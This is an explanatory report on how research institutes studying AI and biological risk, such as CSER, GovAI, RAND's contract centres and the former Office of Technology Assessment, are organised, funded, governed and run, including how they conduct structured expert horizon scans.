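# Research institutes on emerging-technology risk: how they are organised, funded and judged

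## What are these institutes, and where did they come from?

Research institutes on emerging-technology risk study the harm new technologies might do and advise governments on how to prevent it. Their main subjects today are advanced AI and engineered biology. RAND, a large American research organisation with roots in military planning, does this work alongside research on many other subjects. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington specialises in it, as did the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024.

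Emerging-technology risk means possible harm from a technology whose capabilities and uses are still changing, so past data are of little use for estimating that harm. For example, insurers can price fire insurance because they have long records of house fires, but nobody has such records for viruses designed with the help of a computer.

Most of these institutes count as think tanks, organisations that produce research and advice meant to inform public policy and that work between universities, government, donors and the media. "Think tank" was nineteenth-century slang for a person's head, and people began applying it to organisations only in the 1950s, according to *Hybrid intellectuals* by the sociologist Thomas Medvetz (2006). The term is loosely defined, and one estimate from 1992 put the number of American think tanks between 115 and 1,400, depending on the definition. On Think Tanks,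 a group that has studied the sector since 2010, describes research centres and charities that adopted the label to gain access to new funds.

### Standing borrowed from four places

Medvetz has the best-known theory of how such organisations work. In *Murky Power* (2012) he calls a think tank a "boundary organization", one that gets its distinctive character and influence from its position between more established institutions. Universities provide staff with doctorates, as well as titles such as "fellow". Politics provides knowledge of who decides what, and when. Business provides money and the habit of selling, and journalism provides speed, plain language and an audience.

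An institute uses the standing it gains in one field to win support in another. A journalist quotes its expert because she looks like a scholar, a donor gives because newspapers quote her, and a congressional aide returns her call partly for both reasons. The institute also has to keep some distance from each field, since it would otherwise become, for example, a university department or a lobby.

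That balancing involves trade-offs, because what impresses one audience can put off another. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams (2018), in *Examining the Link Between Funding and Intellectual Interventions*, give two examples from Medvetz's later work. Heavy corporate backing can weaken an organisation's credibility among scholars, while people in politics and the media often disregard an organisation that produces mostly academic work, because they find it late and ineffectual. They also mention that the Development Policy Centre in Canberra refuses core funding from the Australian government so that it can criticise that government's aid policies.

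Advice is credible if its audience believes it to be sound, salient if it bears on a decision now, and legitimate if the audience thinks its authors produced it fairly. Spending two years on careful work may make advice more credible but no longer salient, because the decision has already been made.

Of the four sources of standing, political access, publicity and donations tend to come together. Scholarship conflicts with them more, because it takes time and often yields an answer too hedged to print. Medvetz therefore saw the main division among think-tank experts as between the academically minded and the politically minded ("wonks" and "hacks" in Washington slang), and he thought the hacks had the advantage. He had interviewed 45 people in and around American think tanks and compiled career data on 1,011 experts at 22 of them.

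In a 2012 brief, *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, he writes that think-tank research tends towards simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific knowledge. He recalls that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts dropped their earlier topics and proposed "terrorism studies". However, in an interview with Bruckner (2015), *The Think Tank Scholar*, he said think tanks can be useful for summarising complicated matters sensibly and putting new issues on the political agenda.

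This may not fully carry over to institutes that study AI or pandemics, because Medvetz looked mainly at general-purpose Washington organisations in the early 2000s. Several of the institutes in this report sit inside universities and hire people who want to publish in journals, which should pull them further towards scholarship. But the second of his good uses is close to what these institutes are set up to do, and the remark about terrorism studies ought to worry people in any field where public alarm and new money arrived together.

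### Why new technologies invite them

Suppose a government asks whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build. The parts of the answer lie with people who rarely meet:

- Virologists know which changes might make a pathogen spread faster or kill more often, and how badly anyone predicts either from a genetic sequence.
- Molecular biologists know the bench work, including the manual skill that no written protocol conveys.
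- Computer scientists can judge what a model does now, what data it would need to do more, and how easily a user could get round its safeguards.
- Statisticians and experimental psychologists can design a fair test of whether a person with an AI model does better than a person without one.
- Political scientists and intelligence analysts study who would want such a weapon, and with what resources.
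- Physicians and public-health specialists estimate how many people would fall ill and how soon a vaccine could follow.
- Lawyers and economists work out where a rule would bite, whether at the AI company or at the firm that sells DNA, and what it would cost honest researchers.

In a 2023 executive order, the United States government asked for a study of how artificial intelligence affects biosecurity. The National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, convened a committee. The project page, *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*, lists twelve members. Most were life scientists and computer scientists, and they included a bioethicist from Google DeepMind and others from Microsoft and the biotechnology industry. Going by their biographies, none had trained in political science or intelligence. The closest to either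 field was a virologist who had co-written a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered general chatbots only as possible helpers for specialised biological software. It used no classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment, so it answered only part of what a minister would want to know. It found that existing biological AI tools could design toxins, which pose a local danger, but that none could design a virus from scratch. Physically producing a virus also remained a serious obstacle.

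The evidence then changed with *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Roughly half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it. With nine successes, the data are compatible with anything from a large drop to a rise of about two and a half times. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated a gain of about 1.4 times, but the range again included no gain.

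In the same month, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than novices with the internet alone. Both results can be true, because working out a procedure on a screen is different from keeping cells alive in a dish. An official needs someone who understands both to explain how reassuring the laboratory result is. It is probably not very reassuring, because the laboratory trial was small and used models from mid-2025.

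By August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked, according to Kovac's report in *Scientific American*, *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*. The researchers used a natural virus as a template and excluded human viruses from the training data, so their result does not directly contradict the committee. Still, it meant that an official relying on the 2025 answer needed an updated one a year later.

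Meanwhile, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research in July 2026. A second policy, issued on November 5, requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes both policies and still treats it as uncertain whether AI-generated designs would work in practice or pose a danger.

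An expert committee disbands after answering the question it was given, which leaves room for a standing institute. The National Academies committee recommended that the government keep watching for new data and capabilities and reassess the risk whenever one crossed a threshold, which is permanent work. An institute can keep virologists and computer scientists on staff and have a ten-page paper ready in the week that officials draft a rule. Where data cannot settle a question, however, an institute's conclusions depend more on its assumptions, and outsiders have less to check them against.

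### Some terms for the work and the money

Specialists at the same institute may work separately or together. In multidisciplinary research, people from several disciplines study the same problem, each with their own methods. A report on AI and biological weapons with one chapter by a virologist and another by a programmer would be multidisciplinary. Interdisciplinary research combines methods or concepts from several disciplines in one result. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) reserves the term for work that integrates them to advance basic understanding or to solve problems beyond the reach of any single field. The laboratory trial fits this definition because its central comparison, four successes against five, depends on a biologist's choice of tasks, a trial designer's randomisation and somebody's knowledge of which AI models to supply. Usage varies,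 though, and *Cross-Disciplinary Research on Learning and Instruction* notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition of either word.

Institutes publish much of their work as grey literature, meaning reports and papers they issue themselves without a journal's peer review. In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who may recommend rejecting it or demand changes. Medvetz told Bruckner that this is scholarship's main advantage over think tanks, whose checks are weaker. But peer review is slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and although its authors released their paper the following February without waiting for a journal, the models they had tested were by then more than half a year old. Grey literature can be careful work, and some organisations recruit their own outside reviewers, but readers have to find out whether a given report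 was reviewed.

Institutes receive two main kinds of funding. They can spend core funding as they choose, while project funding pays for a stated piece of work, often with agreed outputs and dates. Core funding matters in this field because it lets an institute study a danger before any ministry has thought to commission the work. According to Gonzalez Hernando and Williams, however, the trend among think tanks has been towards short grants tied to projects. Where an institute is part of a university, the university is usually its host institution, meaning that it legally employs the staff and holds the money.

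Two further terms concern how money may affect judgement. Funding concentration is the degree to which an institute or a whole field depends on a few donors. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgement, or that would lead a reasonable outsider to trust it less. A conflict can therefore exist even where nobody has distorted a finding.

### From RAND to the AI institutes

Policy research organisations existed before the term did; the Brookings Institution in Washington dates from 1916. The model for technical advice on unprecedented dangers came after the Second World War. RAND began in 1945 as a project of the Douglas Aircraft Company and became independent in 1948, as Medvetz records, doing contract research for the American military. Its economists and mathematicians studied nuclear war, on which they had little data.

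In the second half of the 1960s the task became known as technology assessment, or studying the likely effects of a technology early enough for legislators to act on them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Meanwhile, the number of private think tanks in the United States grew from about 60 in 1970 to 306 in 1996, according to a count that Medvetz cites.

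Johns Hopkins University opened a centre dedicated to biological threats in 1998. Institutes with wider and more unusual remits followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A Cambridge centre followed in 2012. Its founding statement, which Air University, the US Air Force's college, reproduces on a page of links, describes it as the joint initiative of "a philosopher, a scientist, and a software entrepreneur". Most of the scientific work apparently still lay ahead, since the founders were convinced that these dangers needed far more scientific investigation than they were getting.

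The institutes devoted to AI policy are younger. The Centre for the Governance of AI started inside the Oxford institute in 2018 and later became independent, and CSET opened in 2019. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments began hiring specialists of their own, beginning with Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 (now the AI Security Institute). The field is now crowded. Stephen Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) lists twenty groups that do or fund work on AI and biological security, including RAND and CSET, then adds the leading AI companies and "many, many others".

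Much of the early money for this growth came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and at first its members mostly compared charities, asking how many lives a given sum would save if spent on malaria nets. Some of them turned to AI and engineered pandemics because they believed that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be enormously many of them. They argued that even a small cut in the chance of extinction would therefore be worth a great deal, and hardly anyone was funding the work. Critics reject this calculation, or doubt that anyone can tell which research lowers the chance. People can also worry about a pandemic in the next ten years without accepting the argument, and many who take the movement's money do not share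 its philosophy. The movement's largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its grants supported the Future of Humanity Institute and paid for the founding of CSET.

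## How are they organised, and who controls them?

The Future of Humanity Institute was legally part of the University of Oxford, which held its money and set its hiring rules, so donors to the institute were usually, in law, giving to the university. RAND, by contrast, is a nonprofit corporation with its own trustees and payroll. These arrangements determine who wins when an institute and the people above it disagree.

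Four forms are common, and the main powers lie in different hands in each.

| | University centre | Independent nonprofit | US government contract centre | Legislature's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Centre for the Governance of AI | RAND's Arroyo Center | US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 |
| Who appoints the head? | The university | The nonprofit's board | The organisation that runs the centre | A board of legislators |
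| Who employs the staff? | The university | The nonprofit | The organisation that runs the centre | The office |
| Who holds the money? | The university | The nonprofit | The organisation that runs the centre, which bills the agency | The office, from a yearly vote of funds |
| Who reviews reports before release? | Journals' referees, if the authors submit to a journal | Whomever the nonprofit asks | The organisation's own reviewers; the agency also controls what becomes public | Outside experts, then the board |
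| Who can close it? | The university | The board | The sponsoring agency | The legislature |

The last row understates the power of donors. A university centre or a nonprofit that depends on grants may have to close if a large funder loses interest, even if its board or university wants to keep it open.

### The university centre

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, and the centre then grew quickly to a full-time team of fourteen.

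In November 2023 the university grouped CSER with two other centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The other two are the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the nature and ethics of AI, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems. The philosopher Stephen Cave leads the Institute, which is part of the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023). CSER kept its own director, the historian Matthew Connelly, who had arrived from Columbia University that summer.

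In September 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still housed all three centres, and CSER's stated subject was still the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Institute was running master's and doctoral programmes and had announced a new project in July.

Teaching probably gives a centre some protection. A university that has admitted doctoral students cannot easily dismiss their supervisors, and the students' fees give it a reason to keep them. But teaching leaves researchers less time to answer ministers' questions. A merger of this kind also adds a layer of management. CSER's director now deals with an institute and a school as well as the university's central offices, and a school of arts and humanities is a slightly odd place for people who work on engineered viruses and robots.

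A university centre is about as free as any institute can be to decide the content of its work. Nobody at Cambridge has to approve a CSER paper before it appears. But the university controls posts, pay, buildings and whether the centre continues to exist, so it can put considerable pressure on a centre it dislikes without disputing any of its findings. Oxford's institute complained of this kind of administrative pressure before it closed. A centre like CSER also has no right to see government data. Its researchers have to publish something officials want to read, or wait for an invitation.

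### The independent nonprofit

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has tried both arrangements. By its own account, it grew out of research groups at Yale and Oxford. It began inside the Oxford institute, and its founder was Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position at the university, so its affiliation ended.

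Its members set up a nonprofit. They had already been considering one, because they expected it to involve much less administration and because most of their collaborators were by then at other universities, companies and think tanks.

GovAI separated from Oxford gradually. At first it stayed in the same building as its old host. A charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave it temporary fiscal sponsorship, which meant the charity lent GovAI its legal status and handled its money. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, about four years after it left Oxford.

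GovAI's growth is the clearest sign of what it gained. Its core team numbered about ten when it relaunched. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, and its *Team* page listed about 60 people in November 2026. Spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million. That April, GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to central London, and in October it started a fellowship in Washington. It also lends staff to governments through secondments, in which someone works temporarily for a ministry while staying on the institute's payroll. Its researchers have gone to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies. A university centre could have done most of this, but it would have had to persuade the university to sign the leases and, quite possibly, to pay more than its usual salaries.

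An independent institute still needs a lot of administration. Roughly a third of the people on the November list work in operations, hiring, legal affairs or executive support, which a university's central departments would partly handle. About a fifth of the 2025 budget went on premises and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

GovAI also gave up the Oxford name, and it is hard to judge how much this hurt it. By 2021 it had a reputation of its own, and it can still get some academic standing from its affiliates, many of whom hold university posts. A new organisation would probably have lost more by leaving.

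GovAI also gave up an outside authority. A small American board now has ultimate control. In November 2026 its four members were a political scientist, a technology entrepreneur, the interim head of CSET, and the head of a programme at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. The last two run similar work elsewhere, so they can tell good research from bad, which a university's finance committee often cannot. But they belong to the same small field and may share its blind spots, and CSET has received money from the same large donor. The British subsidiary has its own board, and two of its three members were GovAI employees, according to the annual report.

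GovAI's director manages the organisation and, according to its *Governance* page, makes the final decision on consequential matters except those reserved for the board. GovAI asks staff to recuse themselves from decisions where they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. It also reports on that page that most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy and that it has never accepted a donation from a for-profit company.

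GovAI's announcement that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader while working for DeepMind immediately drew an objection, because its research agenda included how far states should control AI companies. GovAI replied that people would recuse themselves where they had a clear conflict, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. The arrangement has since changed, and Dafoe is now one of about 25 outside affiliates, several of whom also work at Google DeepMind. Still, it is awkward that Oxford had kept the two roles apart by refusing a double appointment, which must have looked like bureaucracy at the time.

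An independent institute has no host institution or sponsor to insist on outside review, so it has to arrange its own. GovAI had six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) review a report on whether AI could help a lone attacker cause an epidemic. Luca Righetti, who wrote the report, had estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave enough science graduates the necessary skills. The reviewers' median estimates were similar, though all the forecasts were very uncertain. This review was more rigorous than many journal articles receive, but GovAI could have chosen more sympathetic reviewers or skipped the review.

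GovAI did benefit in one way from leaving the Future of Humanity Institute, because it would otherwise have needed a new host when Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

### The contract centre

American government agencies can pay an outside organisation to run a research centre for them over many years. Such a centre is officially called a federally funded research and development center. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* page lists ten with military sponsors, five of which do studies and analysis. RAND runs three of those five, for the Army, the Air Force and the office of the defence secretary, and also runs a centre for the Department of Homeland Security.

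The sums are far larger than those in the rest of the field. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the centre that serves the defence secretary won a task order worth $452.5 million, under a contract that could reach $985.6 million. The order is 38 times what GovAI spent in 2025, though an order of that size may cover several years and subjects far from AI or biology.

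The current rules for these centres are part of the *FAR Overhaul*, a plain-language rewrite of the government's purchasing rules. They allow an agency to sponsor a centre only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The centre then gets special access to government employees, facilities and data, including sensitive data and other companies' trade secrets. Few outside researchers ever see any of this data, though it may be most of the evidence on a question such as which groups are trying to obtain a pathogen.

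In exchange, the centre must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", have no organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It also may not use what it learns to compete with private firms. If a centre could read every missile maker's confidential cost figures and then bid for missile contracts, no company would let the government share its figures.

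A sponsoring agreement lasts five years at most. Before renewing it, the agency must consider whether it still needs the work, whether somebody else could do it, and whether the centre has been efficient, responsive and objective. The head of the agency must approve the decision. If the sponsor no longer wants the centre, another agency may take it over. If none does, the government must phase it out. Opening a new centre is harder. Among other requirements, the sponsor must publish its plan at least 90 days ahead and ensure that the government has people able to judge the centre's work. That last requirement is sensible but probably difficult to meet for advanced AI.

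These rules mostly protect the sponsoring agency from a centre that might favour some company, and do very little to protect the centre from the agency. They do not treat the centre's dependence on the agency as a conflict of interest, and the agency also judges whether the centre has been objective. They require full disclosure to the agency but give the public no equivalent right.

The Army's centre at RAND shows how close the relationship can be. RAND's *About Arroyo* describes a committee of Army leaders, co-chaired by the Army's second-ranking civilian and second-ranking general. The committee gives overall guidance, reviews the yearly research plan and approves individual projects, but it does not write the conclusions. A project that might embarrass the Army could still fail to start, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Outsiders also can't see some of the work that is done,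 because RAND keeps drafts and papers not cleared for public release in a portal that only Air Force department personnel can open.

Defenders of the system usually argue that long relationships make frankness easier. The rules encourage long ties, partly to attract good staff and partly to preserve independence, on the theory that a centre with secure funding need not flatter anyone. In the early 1950s, for example, the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. A team under Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on those bases, and that most of them should stay in the United States. The Air Force had not asked for that answer, but it changed its plans. The team could not have reached its conclusion without detailed knowledge of Air Force operations. Still, one famous success is weak evidence about most reports, and nobody can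 count the studies that sponsors quietly discouraged.

These rules may soon change. The current text is an interim rewrite that differs little in substance from the older wording in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, which RAND still cites. By June 2026 the government had begun to make other parts of the rewrite permanent, but not this one. In *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, the law firm Schwabe highlights a proposal that every purchasing rule not required by statute should expire after four years unless officials renew it. If the proposal is adopted, the duty of objectivity could need renewing.

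The ban on competing for other federal work applies to the centre but not to its parent organisation. RAND can therefore run government centres while also taking other contracts and private gifts. Donors have paid for much of its recent work on AI.

### The office that serves a legislature

Around 1970 members of Congress had to vote on supersonic airliners and missile defences, and they depended for technical facts largely on the agencies and companies seeking money for these projects. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to reduce this dependence. Six senators and six representatives sat on its governing board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for a six-year term, decided which studies to start and authorised their release. Requests came mostly from the chairs of congressional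 committees.

A full study often took a year or two. OTA's staff, who numbered around 200 at the office's height, convened a panel of outside experts and interested parties for each study, and tried to include companies and campaigners who disagreed. Panel members gave advice and criticism but did not have to reach a consensus. Further reviewers read the draft, and only the staff were responsible for the final text. OTA published some 750 reports in this way. In one of them, a 1993 study of weapons proliferation, it estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released over Washington on a calm, clear night, could kill between one and three million people.

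The reports gave options and avoided recommendations. A report on acid rain, for instance, would set out what different cuts in sulphur emissions would cost and which regions would pay, and leave Congress to choose. This was partly self-defence, because the board was split evenly between the parties and any firm recommendation risked losing the support of half its members. There is also a good argument for it in principle, which is that experts can estimate what a policy will do but have no special authority on how much a coal miner's job is worth compared with a lake.

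Listing options without recommending one has weaknesses. Whoever draws up the list has already judged which options deserve consideration. Busy politicians often want an answer. An office that never recommends anything also cannot easily claim credit for a law, which matters when it has to justify its existence.

OTA avoided making recommendations but still reached unwelcome conclusions. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts examine it and then stood by it, which few offices with a single political master could have done.

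Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in forty years, and they had promised to cut Congress's own costs. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost a little over $20 million a year. Its critics thought that its reports came too late to affect votes and that universities, the National Academies or other congressional agencies could do its work. Some Republicans had also distrusted it since the 1970s, when Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, chaired its board. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on the board, led an attempt to save it, and the House voted to continue some of its work in the Library of Congress. The final budget dropped that plan, and OTA closed at the end of September 1995.

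The bipartisan board had protected OTA against attacks on particular reports, but it could not protect the office from a majority that wanted savings and could begin with Congress's own staff. OTA had admirers in both parties, but hardly any voters knew that it existed. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. A House bill in 2019 included $6 million to do so, but the funding did not become law.

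Part of the job has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO carried out a trial technology assessment at Congress's request in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Its assessments usually offer policy options. GAO is much harder to abolish than OTA was, because Congress relies on it for a great deal of other work. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a single fifteen-year term with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders has suggested names. But GAO has no board of legislators to choose its technology studies and defend them. It is also used to auditing what agencies have already done, and it is unclear whether such an organisation can be equally good at describing dangers that have not yet occurred.

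European parliaments were copying OTA before Congress closed it, and they have used quite different structures:

- France's office, created in 1983, consists of deputies and senators, who put their own names to the reports.
- The European Parliament has had a panel of its members since 1987, which commissions studies from outside researchers.
- Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology started in 1989 with charitable money, before Parliament took over the cost. It is best known for short briefings, traditionally of four pages.
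- The German Bundestag has bought its assessments since 1990 from a research institute in Karlsruhe, on five-year contracts rather like those of the American contract centres.

A four-page briefing avoids OTA's problem with deadlines but has little room for new research. European offices can also be closed. Denmark withdrew public funding from its Board of Technology in the early 2010s, and the board continued as a private foundation.

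### Independence, access, speed and a borrowed name

No form of organisation has every advantage, and the conflict between independence and access is the hardest to avoid. An agency shares its secrets with people it pays and can dismiss. These precautions are reasonable, but sceptics will cite them when a centre's report suits the agency.

An institute's independence is different from its reputation for independence. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams use the term "cognitive autonomy" for an audience's belief that a judgement comes mainly from a search for the truth and owes little to outside pressure. A contract centre may be scrupulously honest and still lack cognitive autonomy in the eyes of people who cannot check its classified evidence. Audiences give university centres more benefit of the doubt, perhaps too much. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams also warn that applied, externally funded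 work is reducing the distance between university researchers and the people who fund and use their results. A Cambridge centre that depends on two or three donors may be less independent than its university affiliation suggests.

Another drawback of using a university's name is that the university can withdraw it, as GovAI found in 2021. An institute can reduce that risk by building its own reputation while it still has the university's name, but this takes years, and meanwhile it must follow the university's rules.

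Speed seems to depend less on legal form than one might expect. The panels and outside reviewers that made OTA's studies trustworthy also made them slow, and GovAI's report on epidemics would presumably have come out sooner without its eleven reviewers. A contract centre can respond quickly when it already has staff with clearances and a standing agreement, and the rules require its sponsor to consider its ability to do so at every renewal. An independent nonprofit can publish immediately without anyone's permission, but this helps most when the evidence is already public.

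The right form of institute for a government therefore depends on the question. A contract centre would be well placed to supply the threat assessment that the National Academies committee on AI and biology left out. But to find out whether the defence department's own use of AI was safe, a careful minister would want at least one answer from people the department does not pay.

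## How do they get different disciplines to work together?

An institute that employs a virologist and a computer scientist may still get two separate chapters from them. Institutes use several methods to get a joint result, from careful hiring to formal scoring procedures.

One way is to hire someone trained in both fields, who can notice when a programmer's model assumes something about viruses that virologists would reject. Such people are scarce, and their training in the second field is often shallower than in the first. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) describes interviews with 18 American humanities scholars who had won fellowships to study another discipline. One, a historian who had studied theology, thought she had become a better "channeler" of the subject but would not publish in a theology journal.

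An institute can also recruit someone to work on a particular problem and leave the discipline open. For *Delivering on the promise*, Bolger (2021) interviewed 30 leaders, staff and academics at four American sustainability institutes, which bring together climate scientists, economists, lawyers and others. One had looked for a scholar to help it think about human well-being, without naming a discipline.

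Joint authorship forces people to settle what they both believe, because they have to put their names to the same text, but it can be very slow. One of Bolger's interviewees recalled a two-year project in which the team spent at least a year and a half trying to understand each other, which is longer than an institute that writes for ministers usually has.

Some institutes rely on staff who translate between specialists, or between specialists and officials. An official who reads that a mutation makes a virus more virulent may think it spreads faster, when the virologist means that it makes people sicker. Bolger describes institute leaders who translate in the other direction, turning a practical problem from a ministry or a company into a question that researchers want to answer. He thinks institutes should train people for this job, because many academics he met were collaborating by instinct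 and seemed unaware of the published guidance. A translator can leave out a doubt that the specialist thought essential, so the specialist ought to see the final text.

In a scenario exercise, participants act out an invented crisis. In 2018, for example, the Johns Hopkins centre on biological threats had former officials and other experts play the American president's security advisers during a pandemic of an engineered virus. Specialists can learn from such an exercise which of their facts an official would ask for first, but not how likely the crisis is, because the organisers made it up.

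### A horizon scan, step by step

Where data are lacking, an institute can ask experts for their judgement, but an ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect it because senior people tend to speak first and others then agree with them. Structured expert elicitation replaces the open meeting with fixed steps, typically private scoring, a discussion and a second round of private scoring. Many versions descend from the Delphi technique, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s.

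Some elicitations produce probabilities, like the forecasts GovAI collected on AI and epidemics. Horizon scanning has a looser aim, which is to pick out early developments that deserve attention before they become widely known. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led two scans of biological engineering. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, used 27 participants from Britain and the United States. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used 38 from six continents, and proceeded as follows:

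1. Six organisers chose the participants. They wanted a balance between areas such as plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and about half the group had not taken part in 2017. Of the 38, 23 came from the natural sciences and 15 from the social sciences and humanities.
2. The organisers asked each participant for two to five issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. A whole topic, such as research that gives viruses new abilities, was too broad, while a particular change in the rules for it might qualify. Merging duplicates left 83 issues.
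3. Participants privately gave every issue a different score between 0 and 1,000, and noted whether they had heard of it before. The 41 best went forward.
4. At least two participants did background research on each surviving issue as its "cynics". In October 2019, 25 of the 38 met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed it had to keep quiet until three others had spoken.
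5. Participants privately scored the issues again, and the group kept the top 20.

Participants in the 2017 scan cut 70 issues to 34 and then 20 in much the same way. Before the workshop, they saved two issues that were about to be dropped, and at the end they voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they considered outside the subject.

The organisers standardised the scores before adding them up, because some people use the whole scale and others only a small part of it. They subtracted each person's average from that person's scores, then divided the results by the person's standard deviation, which measures how spread out their scores are.

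An invented example shows how the scoring works and how a second round can change it. A virologist, an engineer and a lawyer score four issues, and the two with the best scores are kept. Gene drives are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. Cloud laboratories use robots to run experiments for customers who send instructions online. The virologist and the engineer first rank cloud laboratories low because they see outsourcing as routine. The lawyer then points out that a cloud laboratory's operators may never ask what an experiment is for. Each cell gives the first-round figure, then the second.

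| Issue | Virologist | Engineer | Lawyer | Average standardised score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives | 800 → 800 | 540 → 540 | 700 → 700 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 1 → 2 |
| Vaccines grown in edible plants | 600 → 400 | 560 → 520 | 300 → 300 | 0.15 → −0.75 | 2 → 3 |
| Cloud laboratories | 200 → 600 | 520 → 560 | 900 → 900 | −0.15 → 1.04 | 3 → 1 |
| Pig organs for transplant | 400 → 200 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | −0.75 → −1.04 | 4 → 4 |

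The virologist's first scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 224, so her 200 for cloud laboratories standardises to −1.34. A plain average would give the engineer's scores almost no weight, because they span only 60 points, and would have put cloud laboratories second in the first round, ahead of edible vaccines. In the second round the lawyer keeps the same scores, but the other two revise theirs, and cloud laboratories move from third place to first. The table would be the same if the lawyer had been persuasive but wrong, so it can't be used to tell whether the revised scores are more accurate.

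The rankings changed even more in the real scan, where 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the final top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 of the original 38 participants missed the workshop, so some of the change may reflect a different set of voters.

The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates. Two people proposed more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative issues reached the final list, compared with about a quarter of all issues. The numbers are small, but they suggest experts will take an odd idea seriously if somebody has permission to raise it.

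### What scoring twice can and cannot correct

The procedure can reduce the influence of outspoken participants and generous scorers, and it lets participants fill gaps in one another's knowledge, but it cannot correct a blind spot they all share. Most participants in 2020 still came from rich countries, and few came from industry or government. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among those who missed the workshop.

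Averages can also hide disagreement. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in their first round with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.15. They call this agreement substantial, and it is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is low. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.11. An official who sees only the final 20 would not know this. Kemp and colleagues did publish their anonymous score sheets, so readers can check the spread.

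The final list also does not rank dangers. The 2017 group left out extreme risks from small malicious groups because bioengineers already discussed them widely, and it left out other topics because they seemed too improbable or too far off. These omissions make sense when scanning for novelty, but they make the list unsuitable for setting a biosecurity budget.

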